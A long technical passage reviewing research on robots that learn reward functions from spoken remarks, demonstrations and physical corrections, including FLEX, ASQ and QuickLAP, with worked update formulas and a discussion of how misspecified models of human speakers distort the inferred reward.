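The researchers also trained the system on a real robot arm, using 1,200 demonstrations from two experts, covering 50 preferences. The robot then used its learned reward to choose among recorded trajectories. Its poor choices lost 44.8% less reward than the baseline's when it used GPT-4o's masks, and 59.4% less when it used perfect masks.

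### Do words choose the features and demonstrations set the weights?

*Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior*, published in October 2026, argues for this division of labour. After each remark, its system, FLEX, adds, broadens and removes features, in that order, then learns the weights from demonstrations. It adds first so that it can also broaden the new feature, and removes last so that it evaluates each feature in its final form.

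The argument begins with a speaker who sees what the robot does and comments on how it differs from what she wants. Her remark could depend on both the features and the weights. The paper then assumes that the weights make no difference:

P(remark | Φ*, θ*, Φ, θ) = P(remark | Φ*, Φ)

Φ* and θ* are the features and weights the person has in mind, and Φ and θ are the robot's. The method assumes that her sentence indicates which features matter and her demonstration indicates their weights. The paper acknowledges that "Stay even further away from the laptop" violates this assumption, because "even further" concerns the weight, and FLEX ignores those words.

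The first experiment used seven navigation tasks, each with a different fault in the robot's feature list. On a scale where 0 is the worst possible behaviour and 1 the best, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored 1.00 when the list only needed a new feature, but 0.59 when an existing feature needed broadening. Asking GPT-4o to rewrite the whole list at once gave scores from 0.64 to 0.99.

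In a longer test, a simulated arm carried coffee through five scenes. In the fourth, a phone overlapped with a laptop. The robot's only relevant feature was distance to the laptop, but this kept it away from the phone too, so the owner saw nothing wrong. In the fifth scene the laptop was gone, and the robot ignored the phone. The remark "Don't spill on my phone too" then led FLEX to broaden the feature to all electronics. Across this test and two similar ones, FLEX learned the right reward after one or two remarks and kept it, while the other methods got worse as they collected irrelevant features.

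Twelve people also typed corrections for FLEX and two other methods. Compared with the method that could only add features, they rated FLEX significantly higher for task performance, understanding what they wanted and avoiding unintended changes. However, the researchers had told them which preference to teach and shown them the target trajectory.

These results are good evidence for editing the list in all three ways, but they don't test whether remarks should choose the features and demonstrations should set the weights. Every method received the remarks, and none used them to set weights. A proper test would also have let remarks set the weights and demonstrations choose the features.

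The closest available comparison comes from the method that could only add features. In *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (2024), Peng, Li and colleagues had a language model compare a demonstration with the robot's best attempt and name a feature that explained the difference. The table averages their results for scenes in which the relevant object had moved.

| Features from | Weights from | Three grid tasks | Four arm tasks |
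|---|---|---|---|
| Language model, using the demonstration | Demonstrations | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Language model, using only a description of the task and scene | Demonstrations | 0.83 | 0.52 |
| Language model, using only a description of the task and scene | Language model | 0.79 | 0.57 |
| None (the robot used raw measurements) | Demonstrations | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Random trajectory | – | 0.56 | 0.37 |

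Without good features, learning from demonstrations was no better than picking a trajectory at random. This supports the idea that features should come from somewhere other than the demonstrations. But the language model chose better features when it could see the demonstration, so demonstrations also help show which features matter. On the arm tasks, weights made up by the language model did slightly better on average than weights learned from demonstrations. The comparison is rough because it used three runs per task and no remarks from a person about what the robot had done wrong.

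Other work also crosses the proposed line. *GIFT* (Amin, Dennler and Bobu, 2026) used a language model to infer a general aim, such as keeping liquids away from electronics, from demonstrations without any remark. *Showing versus Doing* (2026), a 2016 paper posted online this October, models people who demonstrate in order to teach. It predicts that they choose the behaviour that best distinguishes the true reward function from others. For example, a teacher might walk over a coloured tile just to show that the colour is harmless.

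A remark such as "move farther from the stove" identifies both a feature and the direction in which to change it, and *Trajectory Improvement and Reward Learning from Comparative Language Feedback* uses that direction to learn the reward. Customers in FlightPref also revealed a good deal in words about how they weighted different features.

The division is still a sensible default, because most people find it easier to name a laptop than to say how many points each centimetre is worth. It can also work with other kinds of feedback. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), people name a quality in their own words and then say which of two trajectories is better on it. But the evidence doesn't justify discarding the information about weights in a remark.

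### When the robot asks about a feature

Even with the right features, a demonstration can mislead the robot if the person neglected one of them. Somebody concentrating on keeping a mug upright might pass the laptop at a different distance each time, although she does care about it. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe this with a separate rationality parameter for each feature:

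P(ξ | θ, β) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ Φᵢ(ξ))

If βᵢ is zero, the person ignored feature i while demonstrating, and every value of θᵢ fits the demonstration equally well. The robot can't tell this case from one where θᵢ is zero because she doesn't care about the feature.

Their system, ASQ, first looks for neglected features, as the robot does in their *Asking Smarter Questions*. It picks out features that vary unusually widely across the demonstrations. To judge what is unusual, it compares the demonstrations with those of simulated demonstrators who did or did not attend to each feature. It also uses a language model to rule out features that are probably irrelevant to the task. ASQ therefore responds to inconsistency in the demonstrations and doesn't check whether the learned reward looks wrong.

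The robot then states its problem in a sentence such as "I am uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop" and asks for new demonstrations that focus on this feature. It doesn't ask the person to explain anything in words. When learning from the new demonstrations, it assigns a high β to the feature it named and a low β to the others.

In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, ASQ generally learned faster than a robot that asked about random features. Merker and colleagues then had 12 people guide a real robot arm, which asked for demonstrations in three ways: without comment, after showing what it would do, or by naming the feature. The reward score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the feature and fell by 0.018 and 0.016 with the other two requests.

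Most of this small gain seems to come from the robot knowing what the new demonstrations were about. When Merker and colleagues left out the separate β values, the score fell by 0.017 even after the robot had named the feature. When they used the values in every condition, the three requests no longer differed significantly. The robot also always named the right feature, so the study didn't test whether ASQ could find it. Participants didn't report less effort when the robot named a feature, and only five of the 12 preferred such requests.

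### What a mask leaves out

The same study shows how easily people can name a feature without making the desired direction clear. The researchers had told everyone to keep the mug away from electronics. But when the robot said it was uncertain about distance to the laptop, some participants showed it a safe working distance and moved closer than before, while others moved as far away as they could. The standard deviation of the laptop feature across participants was 0.137, compared with 0.062 when the robot asked without comment.

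A mask also doesn't record how strong a preference is. "I'd rather you kept away from the laptop" and "Never go near the laptop" produce the same mask. Demonstrations may not show the difference either, because a person might take the same wide curve around the laptop in both cases.

Trade-offs are even harder to learn. Suppose the owner of the mug says, "Keep away from the laptop and stay low." The mask removes edge distance, so her path scores 2a − 2c higher than the straight one. An owner with a = 1.5 and c = −0.5 cares three times as much about the laptop as about height, and one with a = 0.5 and c = −1.5 cares three times as much about height as about the laptop. Both would score the demonstrated path 4 points higher, so the robot can't tell which kind of owner she is. It needs to see her choose between a low path near the laptop and a high path far from it, or hear her say whether the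 laptop or height matters more.

The language model can also choose the wrong features. In 105 trials on the seven navigation tasks, FLEX made mistakes in 8.6% of attempts to add a feature, 5.7% of attempts to broaden one and 3.8% of attempts to remove one. If these mistakes were independent, at least one of the three steps would go wrong about 17% of the time, even with simple remarks about a few objects.

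Broadening is risky because more than one category is often reasonable. In an example from Amin and colleagues, a person packs a paintbrush. Modelling clay belongs in the bag too if she is packing art supplies, but not if she is packing painting supplies. A remark about a laptop could likewise be about all electronics, everything expensive or only that laptop.

Language models choose among such readings by what people usually want, so they are most likely to fail an owner with unusual preferences. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their method works only when the language model's expectations match what the person wants. *Preference-Conditioned Language-Guided Abstraction* (2024) partly remedies this by having the robot ask the person when the language model is uncertain about her preference. But the model may be confident it knows why someone wants coffee kept away from a laptop, and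 then the robot won't ask. Suppose this owner is worried only about the noise of the robot's motor during a video call. A robot that concludes she is protecting her electronics from spills will put down the coffee and drive right up to her.

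## A push with a remark: the QuickLAP system

A driver in a semi-autonomous car notices that it is about to pass too close to some traffic cones. She steers away from them and says, "Stay away!" Her steering takes the car farther from the cones but also away from the centre of its lane, and her words don't mention the cones. QuickLAP, which Abi Nader and colleagues presented at the conference Robotics: Science and Systems in 2026, uses the steering and the words together to update the car's reward function.

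### What the car learns from steering alone

QuickLAP extends the push-only method that Bajcsy and colleagues published in 2017. As with a push on a robot's arm, the steering turns the planned trajectory ξ_R into a corrected one, ξ_H. The likelihood of the correction depends on how much it improves the reward:

P(ξ_H | ξ_R, θ) ≈ exp(θ · ΔΦ − λ‖ξ_H − ξ_R‖²)

The feature difference, ΔΦ = Φ(ξ_H) − Φ(ξ_R), is how much the correction changed each feature. The λ term represents the effort of making a large correction. The formula approximates Boltzmann choice without summing over every other correction the person could have made.

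Keeping a full belief about the weights would take too long while the robot is moving, so Bajcsy and colleagues keep only the most probable weights, θ̂. Their prior amounts to a bell curve around the current estimate with variance α. Without the terms that don't involve θ, the logarithm of the posterior is

θ · ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂)² / 2α

This is highest where its slope, ΔΦ − (θ − θ̂)/α, equals zero. The update is therefore

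new θ̂ = θ̂ + α ΔΦ

Each weight moves by its own feature difference, multiplied by α. Without the prior, the likelihood would keep rising as the weights moved further in the direction of the push, so the designer's choice of α largely determines how much the robot learns from each push.

Suppose α = 1, and the driver's steering raises the cone-distance feature by 0.5 and lowers the lane-centring feature by 0.5. The cone weight rises by 0.5, as she would want, but the lane weight also falls by 0.5. A lane weight of 0.3 would become −0.2, and the car would then earn reward for leaving its lane even on a road without cones.

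Bajcsy and colleagues tested the method with ten people and a robot arm that tilted a cup, carried it too high or moved it over a laptop. People used significantly less force and time to correct the arm when it learned from their pushes than when it returned to its original plan. But each task had only one feature to correct besides speed, so the study was unlikely to reveal unwanted changes to other weights.

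Losey and colleagues later addressed this problem by proposing to update only the weight of the feature that changed most. In one simulation, a person wanted the robot to carry a cup lower but tended to pull it towards herself by accident. She had to correct the robot for an average of 5.24 timesteps with the original update and 3.56 with the new one. The new rule would not help the driver if she swerved so far that the lane feature changed more than the cone feature, because the car would then update only the lane weight.

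Both rules also treat successive corrections as independent. A driver who swerves around a cone and then steers back makes two opposite corrections that make sense only together. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) addresses this by learning from the whole sequence.

### A mask, a shift and a confidence

For each intervention, QuickLAP prompts GPT-4o twice. One prompt contains the driver's words and the change in every feature, and GPT-4o returns an attention mask, r, that marks which features are relevant with ones and zeros, as in Masked IRL. For the other prompt, GPT-4o returns a proposed change to each weight, called the shift, μ, and its confidence in that answer, m, from 0 to 1.

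Abi Nader and colleagues expect "Stay away from cones" to produce a mask containing only the cones, a large shift and high confidence. They expect "Stay away!", when a cone and a puddle are both nearby, to produce a mask that may contain both, a smaller shift and moderate confidence.

The mask determines how freely each weight can move. It does this through the precision of the prior, which is 1 divided by its variance:

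Λ = 1 / [α(r + ε)]

Here ε is a very small number. With α = 1, a feature in the mask has a precision of about 1. Abi Nader and colleagues set ε to one millionth in their experiments, so a feature outside the mask had a precision of a million and its weight could barely change.

The shift and the confidence replace a direct model of speech. Abi Nader and colleagues considered it infeasible to specify how likely a driver is to say a particular sentence. They instead assume that she compares the car's behaviour with what she wants, then chooses a remark that would, if the car understood it, move the car's weights to hers. The shift is a noisy reading of that difference, with a Gaussian (bell-curve) likelihood:

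P(μ | θ) = a bell curve over μ with mean θ − θ̂ and variance σ²

Higher confidence gives a smaller variance. In the paper's formula, the standard deviation σ is proportional to (1 − m)/m, where m is the confidence, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If σ equals (1 − m)/m, a confidence of 0.76 gives a variance of about 0.1, and a confidence of 0.24 gives a variance of about 10.

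Like the sentiment regression in the game of coloured shapes, this speaker model has no list of alternative remarks. If it matters that the driver said "Stay away!" rather than "Slow down!", GPT-4o has to account for that when it proposes the shift.

### The update worked through

Combining the steering, the shift and the prior, and again setting the slope to zero, gives a simple formula for each weight:

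change in weight = (σ² ΔΦ + μ) / (Λσ² + 1)

The resulting change to the weight is a weighted average of ΔΦ/Λ, the change the steering alone would make, and μ, the change the words suggest. In the average, the first counts with weight Λσ² and the second with weight 1, so the vaguer the remark, the more the steering counts.

For the cones, suppose the precision is 1, the feature difference is 0.5 and the proposed shift is 1. With a clear remark (variance 0.1), the weight rises by

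(0.1 × 0.5 + 1) / (1 × 0.1 + 1) = 0.95

With a vague remark (variance 10), the weight rises by (10 × 0.5 + 1) / (1 × 10 + 1), or about 0.55. For the lane feature, which the driver didn't mention, suppose the precision is 100, the shift is 0 and the variance is 10. Although the feature fell by 0.5, its weight changes by only −5/1,001, or about −0.005.

| Weight | Steering only | With a clear remark | With a vague remark |
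|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from cones | +0.50 | +0.95 | +0.55 |
| Staying centred in the lane | −0.50 | −0.005 | −0.005 |

Even the vague remark prevents nearly all of the unwanted change to the lane weight if the mask is right. But suppose the swerve also brought the car nearer a puddle, lowering that feature by 0.5, and GPT-4o includes the puddle in the mask without proposing a shift. With a variance of 10, the puddle weight falls by 0.45, almost as much as it would have without the remark.

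QuickLAP also keeps no record of how certain its estimates have become. The mask sets the precision again at every intervention, so the tenth remark about cones can move the weight as far as the first. This lets the car follow a driver who changes her mind, but one badly interpreted remark can also undo the effect of several correctly interpreted ones.

### Simulated drivers

Abi Nader and colleagues tested the system in four driving scenarios with up to six features, including speed and distance from cones, puddles and other cars. A simulated driver intervened four times per run. The researchers generated the corrected trajectories by running the car's planner with the true weights, and paired each with one of six remarks, ranging from "Be careful" to "Steer clear of the cone." They measured the error in the proportions between the learned weights, ignoring their overall size.

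| Scenario | Steering only | Steering with the mask | QuickLAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cone | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Cone and puddle | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.08 |
| Cone, puddle and car, three lanes | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Cones, puddles and cars, four lanes | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.21 |

According to the paper's abstract, QuickLAP reduces error by over 70% compared with steering alone and with simpler ways of combining the two signals. Against steering alone, the reduction is that large only in the two simplest scenarios. It is 23% with three lanes, 35% with four lanes and 59% for the average of all four scenarios. The lowest error, 0.08, is very uncertain because its standard error is 0.11.

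The smaller gains in the busier scenarios may have to do with the simulated driver's remarks, which were all meant to keep the car away from cones. In these scenarios, her true weight was higher for distance from other cars (50) than for distance from cones (40).

The mask alone helped much less than the mask and shift together. In a separate simulation with a robot arm, where the remarks included "Go left" and "AHH!", the mask reduced the error only from 0.102 to 0.100, while QuickLAP reduced it to 0.044. The mask can stop the wrong weights from moving, but the right one still rises slowly if only the push updates it. Part of QuickLAP's advantage may therefore come from the size of its steps. GPT-4o could propose a shift several times larger than the feature difference, and the comparison didn't test masked pushes with equally large steps.

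The error, averaged over the scenarios, was 0.17 with "Steer clear of the cone" and 0.28 with "Be careful", compared with 0.51 for steering alone. "Be careful" doesn't mention cones, distance or lanes, but GPT-4o could still interpret it because the prompt listed what the steering had changed.

Even the "language-only" version used the push. It left the push out of the update formula, but GPT-4o still saw it in the prompt and used it to interpret the words. This version did about as well as the full system, with errors of 0.202 and 0.206 in the four-lane scenario and 0.043 and 0.044 with the arm. When the researchers removed the push from the prompt too, the error was significantly higher than the full system's, because GPT-4o could no longer tell what vague remarks referred to.

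### Twelve experts and fifteen other drivers

In a pilot study, 12 expert users saw the path a simulated robot arm was supposed to take, then corrected the arm with a hand-held controller while explaining their corrections aloud. After three rounds of corrections, QuickLAP and the language-only version had similar errors, both lower than those of the push-only method.

The main study had 15 non-expert participants, who used a steering wheel and pedals to correct a simulated car. Each participant saw the desired driving behaviour beforehand and tried all three systems, each in a different scenario. They then answered questions on a seven-point scale and ranked the systems.

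| Measure | Push only | Language only | QuickLAP | QuickLAP significantly better than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.46 | Both |
| Average rank (3 is best) | 1.67 | 1.80 | 2.53 | Both |
| Understandable | 2.03 | 3.40 | 3.83 | Push only |
| Collaborative | 2.40 | 3.23 | 3.50 | Push only |
| Easy to use | 2.00 | 2.17 | 2.53 | Neither |
| Predictable | 2.30 | 2.37 | 2.80 | Neither |

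QuickLAP's error was 21% lower than the push-only method's, a useful improvement but much smaller than the average improvement in the simulations. The evidence is moderate, with p = 0.040 against the push-only method and p = 0.015 against the language-only version. The averages for the 15 people are quite noisy because the scenarios differed in difficulty and each person used each system in only one of them.

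QuickLAP scored highest for ease of use and predictability, but the differences were not significant and all the scores were below 3. Abi Nader and colleagues suspect this is because participants had to both steer and speak with every system, even when the car ignored what they said. People who only had to steer might have found the push-only method easiest to use. Bajcsy and colleagues also found no significant difference in predictability between an arm that learned from pushes and one that did not, so learning faster may not make a robot's next move easier to anticipate.

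The system was also slow for use in a car. Recording the remark took about one second, transcribing it took one to two, and each of the two calls to the language model took 0.4 to 1.5. The total was 2.8 to 6 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 39 to 83 metres. Abi Nader and colleagues expect that smaller models and on-device transcription could bring the total below one second.

### Why the push mattered more to non-experts

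The update formula suggests why leaving out the push made so little difference in simulation. Without the term for the push, the change in the cone weight is μ / (Λσ² + 1). The push adds little when GPT-4o interprets a remark confidently, but it supplies most of the change when GPT-4o is unsure. In the worked example, leaving out the push reduces the increase in the weight from 0.95 to 0.91 for a clear remark and from 0.55 to 0.09 for a vague one.

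The simulated remarks matched the car's features well. "Avoid the obstacle", for example, referred to the cone, and GPT-4o's input showed that the steering had increased the distance from it. Non-experts, however, often made remarks such as "move to the right lane". The car had a feature for staying centred in a lane, but none for which lane it was in. According to Abi Nader and colleagues, QuickLAP relied more on the steering in such cases, while the language-only version had only the remarks to use.

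The explanation fits the formula and the results, including the small difference between the two versions in the expert pilot. But the experts also did a different task with a different controller, so their expertise may not be the only reason the difference was small. A direct test would compare GPT-4o's confidence in the two groups' remarks.

Relying on the steering also solves only part of the problem, because no setting of the existing weights can represent a preference for the right lane. QuickLAP works with a fixed list of features, whereas the method in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* could add one for this preference.

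### When the words and the steering disagree

One participant told the car to "stay away" from an obstacle while mistakenly steering towards it. Suppose the steering lowers the distance feature by 0.5 and GPT-4o still proposes a shift of +1. The push-only method would lower the weight by 0.5, teaching the car to drive closer to obstacles. QuickLAP would raise the weight by 0.86 if the remark has a variance of 0.1, but lower it by 0.36 if the variance is 10.

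In this example, the words outweigh the push when the variance is below 2, which requires GPT-4o's confidence to be above about 0.41. "Stay away" names no object, so its confidence could easily be lower. Its prompt also shows that the driver moved closer to the obstacle, which might lower its confidence further. Abi Nader and colleagues report that QuickLAP prevented the wrong kind of weight change in this case. The result is encouraging, but it is a single case, and they acknowledge that they have not formally analysed how QuickLAP handles contradictions.

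Averaging is also an odd way to resolve a contradiction between what the driver says and what she does. With a variance of 1, the weight in the example would rise by 0.25, a compromise between wanting more distance and wanting less, when she probably meant one or the other. A robot that kept a full belief could assign a probability to each possibility, then ask her which was right. QuickLAP keeps one estimate per weight, so it can't represent the disagreement.

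A driver's steering and words can contradict each other even when both are correct. She might steer towards the cones to avoid a cyclist and say "Stay away from the cones" because she wants the car to avoid them once the road is clear. Her steering concerns the present moment, while her words concern a general preference, much like the two aims of the customers in FlightPref. Averaging the two signals would understate how much she cares about avoiding cones.

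### Is the push counted twice?

The push enters QuickLAP through the update formula and again through the prompts. This isn't necessarily a mistake. The joint likelihood of a push and a remark is

P(push, remark | θ) = P(push | θ) × P(remark | push, θ)

The last factor allows the meaning of a remark to depend on the push. "Stay away!" is hard to interpret unless you know what the driver steered away from, so it makes sense for GPT-4o to take the push into account. However, the system then treats the shift as a separate reading of the driver's preferences, with errors unrelated to those of the push. If GPT-4o bases the shift partly on the push, an accidental movement affects both readings.

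Suppose the driver's hand slips, which raises the cone feature by 0.5, and she says only "Be careful." If GPT-4o copies the push and proposes a shift of 0.5, the average is still 0.5, so the slip has the same effect as it would without the remark. If GPT-4o instead treats the slip as a strong preference, it can propose a shift of up to 2.5, because Abi Nader and colleagues cap each shift at five times the feature difference. At that cap, with a variance of 0.1, the cone weight would rise by 2.3, more than four times as much as from the slip alone.

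The cap also means that words can't change a feature's weight when the push left that feature unchanged, because five times zero is zero. If the driver steers without braking and adds "and slow down", the car learns nothing about speed from those words. For the same reason, a household version of QuickLAP would learn nothing from "Avoid rugs" in a room without a rug.

The printed prompt may cause an error in the opposite direction. It labels the weights shown to GPT-4o as those "after a Physical Intervention Update". If this refers to the current push, GPT-4o is estimating how much further the weights should move, while the formula measures the shift from the weights before the push. Suppose the cone weight should rise by 1.5 in total and the push has already supplied 0.5. The correct answer to the prompt is 1, which the formula turns into a total increase of 0.95 when the variance is 0.1.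 An answer of 1.5, measured from the original weights, would have given 1.41. However, according to the paper's main text, the prompt contains the weights before the update, so it isn't clear whether this error occurred in the experiments.

### How much depends on GPT-4o's estimates

The formula gives the best combination of push and words only if GPT-4o's shifts are unbiased, meaning correct on average, and its confidence is calibrated, meaning it matches the accuracy of the shifts. Abi Nader and colleagues state both assumptions and consider them reasonable in practice, but do not test them directly.

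The shifts may be biased. The prompt limits them to between 0 and 6, but the true cone weight was 40 in three driving scenarios and 20 in the other. If a car starts with a cone weight near zero, a correct shift would be far outside that range. The error measure doesn't detect this problem because it ignores the overall size of the weights. The weights can still have the right proportions, but only if GPT-4o underestimates every shift by the same factor.

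The range also contains no negative numbers, although a later part of the prompt asks for a change "with direction". If GPT-4o followed the range literally, a driver could not lower a weight by saying "You don't need to stay so far from the puddles". The driving simulations didn't test this, because all the remarks in them asked for more caution.

Miscalibrated confidence is hardest to correct when it is too high. If GPT-4o misinterprets a remark with very high confidence, the variance is close to zero and the formula gives the push almost no weight, even when the push was right. Low confidence is safer because the system relies on the push instead, but then makes little use of what the driver said.

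The study with non-experts shows that GPT-4o's estimates were good enough to improve on the push alone in this driving task. It doesn't show that an estimate with a confidence of 0.9 should be trusted more than one with 0.5, since a fixed variance for every remark might have worked just as well. Abi Nader and colleagues suggest altering the confidence values to see how much the results depend on them. Researchers could also collect remarks from people teaching known weights, as the participants in these studies did, and check whether the shifts with the highest confidence are the most accurate.

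## When the robot is wrong about how people speak

QuickLAP relies on GPT-4o's confidence matching its accuracy, and every robot that learns from remarks relies on some assumption about the speaker. In most of the rug examples, the robot knew how reliably its owner chose her words and what else she could have said, but a real robot has to guess both.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) found in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* that a small error in the robot's model of a person can, in the worst case, cause an arbitrarily large error in the reward the robot infers. Under assumptions they consider reasonable, however, the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. A designer therefore needs to know which mistakes about how people speak cause the largest errors in the inferred reward.

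### Expecting too much care

Suppose the owner chooses her words with β = 1 but the robot assumes β = 5. When she says "Avoid the rug", the robot raises its probability that she minds the rug from 0.33 to 0.999, but the correct figure is 0.66. About a third of the owners who say this want something else, so the robot is wrong about a third of the time despite being nearly certain.

Such certainty is hard to undo. If the owner then says "stay where you are", a robot that assumes β = 1 stays put, but one that assumes β = 5 is still 92% sure that she minds the rug, so it sets off around the rug even though she has just told it to stay.

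Ghosal and colleagues recommend fitting β separately for each type of feedback, because the same person may compare trajectories carefully and demonstrate badly. Seven people gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, with slippery controls that made demonstrating hard. For each reward function, they fitted β to the person's feedback on the other four. Compared with the default β of 1, the fitted values improved what the robot learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped particularly when the robot also chose which type of feedback to request.

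In simulations, a fitted β also partly made up for some systematic biases, such as short-sightedness, but it didn't help with people who overestimated their chances of a good outcome.

The study didn't include language, but its method would also work for remarks. A researcher could ask the owner to act as somebody who minds the rug and record 20 remarks, the amount of feedback Ghosal and colleagues used for calibration in their simulations. At β = 1, about seven of the 20 would be something other than "avoid the rug". At β = 5, usually none would be, and very rarely more than one, so 20 remarks would easily distinguish the two values. It would be harder to get a person to adopt a reward function on request, a problem Ghosal and colleagues acknowledge. The owner may also speak more carefully when acting a part in a quiet room than when holding a hot pan.

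*MAVRL* (2026) tests much larger errors in β. In one condition, simulated people compare trajectories with β = 0.01 while the learning system assumes β = 5. If two trajectories differ in reward by 2, these people pick the better one 50.5% of the time, but the system predicts they will do so more than 99.99% of the time. The tests cover comparisons, demonstrations, ratings and stops, but not remarks.

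### The same remark three times

Now suppose the robot has the right β, and the owner says "avoid the rug" three times. If the robot treats the remarks as independent, it multiplies their likelihoods:

0.665³ / (0.665³ + 0.164³ + 0.175³) = 0.97

Jeon and colleagues' formula for combining feedback assumes this independence. It would be right if the owner chose afresh each time, with the same chance of choosing badly. But people often repeat themselves because they think nobody heard. In that case the second and third remarks are copies of the first, and the probability should stay at 0.66.

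A sounder model allows for both possibilities. If c is the probability that a repetition is just a copy, then

P(she repeats the remark | r) = c + (1 − c) × P(remark | r)

With c = 0.5, three identical remarks raise the probability that she minds the rug to 0.80. A designer could estimate c from recordings of people talking to robots. A language model that simulates the speaker could also account for copying if its prompt includes the earlier remarks, because it would then predict some repetition whatever the owner wants.

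The robot's response to the first remark also matters. Suppose it stayed put. If its owner wanted that, she could now keep quiet, so silence becomes one of her alternatives, and it would leave the robot where it is. If she says "avoid the rug" again, the probability that she wants the robot to stay drops from 0.17 to 0.04. The repetition is informative because she has seen how the robot understood her the first time.

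### Too few alternatives or too many

A robot can leave out something the speaker might have said, as it did when "stay where you are" was missing from its list. It can also assume she considered an option that she didn't. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts because its flashy wrapping makes it the only pack she notices. A robot that assumes she also saw the cheaper pack concludes that she likes flashy wrapping and higher prices.

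An owner who doesn't know that the robot can wait is in a similar position. The table gives the average reward in the rug example over all three owners and everything they might say, with β = 1. The robot always picks the trajectory with the highest expected reward, except that it obeys "stay where you are" even if the remark isn't on its list.

| Remarks the owner considers | Remarks on the robot's list | Average reward |
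|---|---|---|
| All three | All three | 1.41 |
| All three | Without "stay where you are" | 1.09 |
| Without "stay where you are" | Without "stay where you are" | 0.99 |
| Without "stay where you are" | All three | 0.82 |

The average loss is 0.32 when the list is too short and 0.17 when it is too long. But the whole loss from the long list falls on the owner who wants the robot to stay. She never thinks of asking, the robot takes her silence as evidence that she doesn't want it to stay, and it moves every time.

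Freedman and colleagues used four grid maps with lava to test five ways that a robot's list of the demonstrations a person considered can be wrong. The simulated person always gave the best demonstration she had considered. In four of the five cases, the average loss in reward was 0.23 or less, and it was sometimes slightly negative. In the fifth case, where the person and the robot each considered demonstrations that the other did not and only the robot considered the best one, the average loss was 2.06. A few large losses produced this average. The worst was 24.7, while the median was zero.

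The disasters happened when the person chose the least bad of several poor paths and the robot's list contained only better ones. Her choice then looked like the worst available, so the robot concluded that she liked long paths through lava. Freedman and colleagues suggest using a long list, which is more likely to include the worse options she rejected.

Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, give the opposite advice. In their main example, a person steers a robot arm with a joystick and can't help spilling some coffee. A robot that assumes she could have kept the cup upright may infer that she wants the coffee spilled. They proved that, when a person always picks her best option, a robot that assumes she has too many options can become certain of the wrong reward, while one that assumes too few at worst learns nothing.

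Their robot builds its list from the person's own demonstrations and from noisier or simpler versions of them. In a study with ten students and three tasks, it estimated the reward more accurately than a robot that assumed people could demonstrate anything. The tasks should have favored a short list, because the researchers designed every one so that nobody could show the desired motion.

The two papers disagree about which error makes a robot overconfident. Freedman and colleagues usually found overconfidence when the list was too short, while Jonnavittula and Losey proved that it comes from a list that is too long. The papers may disagree because they treat mistakes differently. If the person never errs, an extra alternative can only rule out more reward functions, but under ordinary Boltzmann choice it can also weaken the evidence. Suppose a designer adds nine paraphrases of "avoid the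 rug" to the robot's list. Hearing the original remark then raises the probability that the owner minds the rug to only 0.41, because owners who want something else now have ten ways of making the same mistake.

*LESS is More* (2020) describes the same problem with trajectories. If one path goes left and one equally good path goes right, Boltzmann choice gives each a probability of 0.5. Adding two near-copies of the right path cuts the probability of going left to 0.25, although the person's reasons for going left haven't changed. The paper's alternative model limits the effect of similar options. For speech, a robot could group remarks with the same meaning and count each group as one alternative, which would restore the 0.66. Grouping matters if a designer adds remarks from a language model to the list, since many of them will be paraphrases.

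None of these three papers tested language, but their results suggest that neither a long nor a short list is always safer. A speaker's limits differ from those of somebody with a joystick. Saying "stay where you are" takes no skill, but the owner has to know that the robot can do it. The robot can therefore correct some errors in its list by telling her what it can do, which is easier than teaching her to use a joystick better.

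### Mistaken, vague, polite and insincere speakers

A lower β makes every poor remark more likely, but real speakers often go wrong in a particular direction. *Human irrationality* (2021) compared robots that knew how a simulated person was irrational with robots that assumed Boltzmann choice with β = 10. The wrong assumption did far more damage than the irrationality itself. In one example, a person who can see only a few steps ahead walks to a nearby reward because she doesn't notice another one farther away. The robot concludes that the farther reward can't be much better.

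The experiment used behaviour rather than speech, but speakers are short-sighted too. An owner may say "go round the rug" without noticing a puddle on the other side. A robot that assumes she saw the puddle will infer that she doesn't mind wet wheels, while one that tracks what she can see would draw no conclusion about puddles.

Vague remarks cause a different problem for Jeon and colleagues' formula. Suppose "be careful" joins the three remarks and, taken literally, allows all three trajectories. Its value under the formula is then the average of all three, which is 0.33 for the owner who minds the rug, 1 for the one in a hurry and 0 for the one who wants the robot to stay. Hearing "be careful" therefore raises the probability that she is in a hurry from 0.33 to 0.38. This absurd result occurs because the formula assumes a vague speaker would be fairly happy with anything. People are more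 often vague because they expect the listener to fill in the rest. Hwang and colleagues use a language model to complete unclear sentences from a demonstration.

Politeness can hide what a speaker wants most. In the mushroom task, Sumers and colleagues build partly on a 2020 model by Yoon, Tessler and colleagues in which polite speech emerges from competing social goals. A simple version for the rug example subtracts 2 from the value of saying "stay where you are" because owners find it rude. With this penalty, a robot that hears "avoid the rug" should assign a probability of 0.35 that the owner wants it to stay, about twice the 0.17 it would assign without considering politeness. The penalty is hard to estimate because it probably varies between owners and may be smaller when they talk to a machine.

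A strategic speaker chooses words for their effect and may not care whether they are true. In simulations by Sumers and colleagues (2021), speakers exaggerated to get a better result, but the human mushroom guides generally preferred true descriptions. An owner's guests might be less helpful, and a child could tell the robot to avoid the rug as a joke.

A robot can allow for this by keeping a second speaker model, in which the remark has nothing to do with what the owner wants:

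P(remark | r) = (1 − ε) × P_sincere(remark | r) + ε / 3

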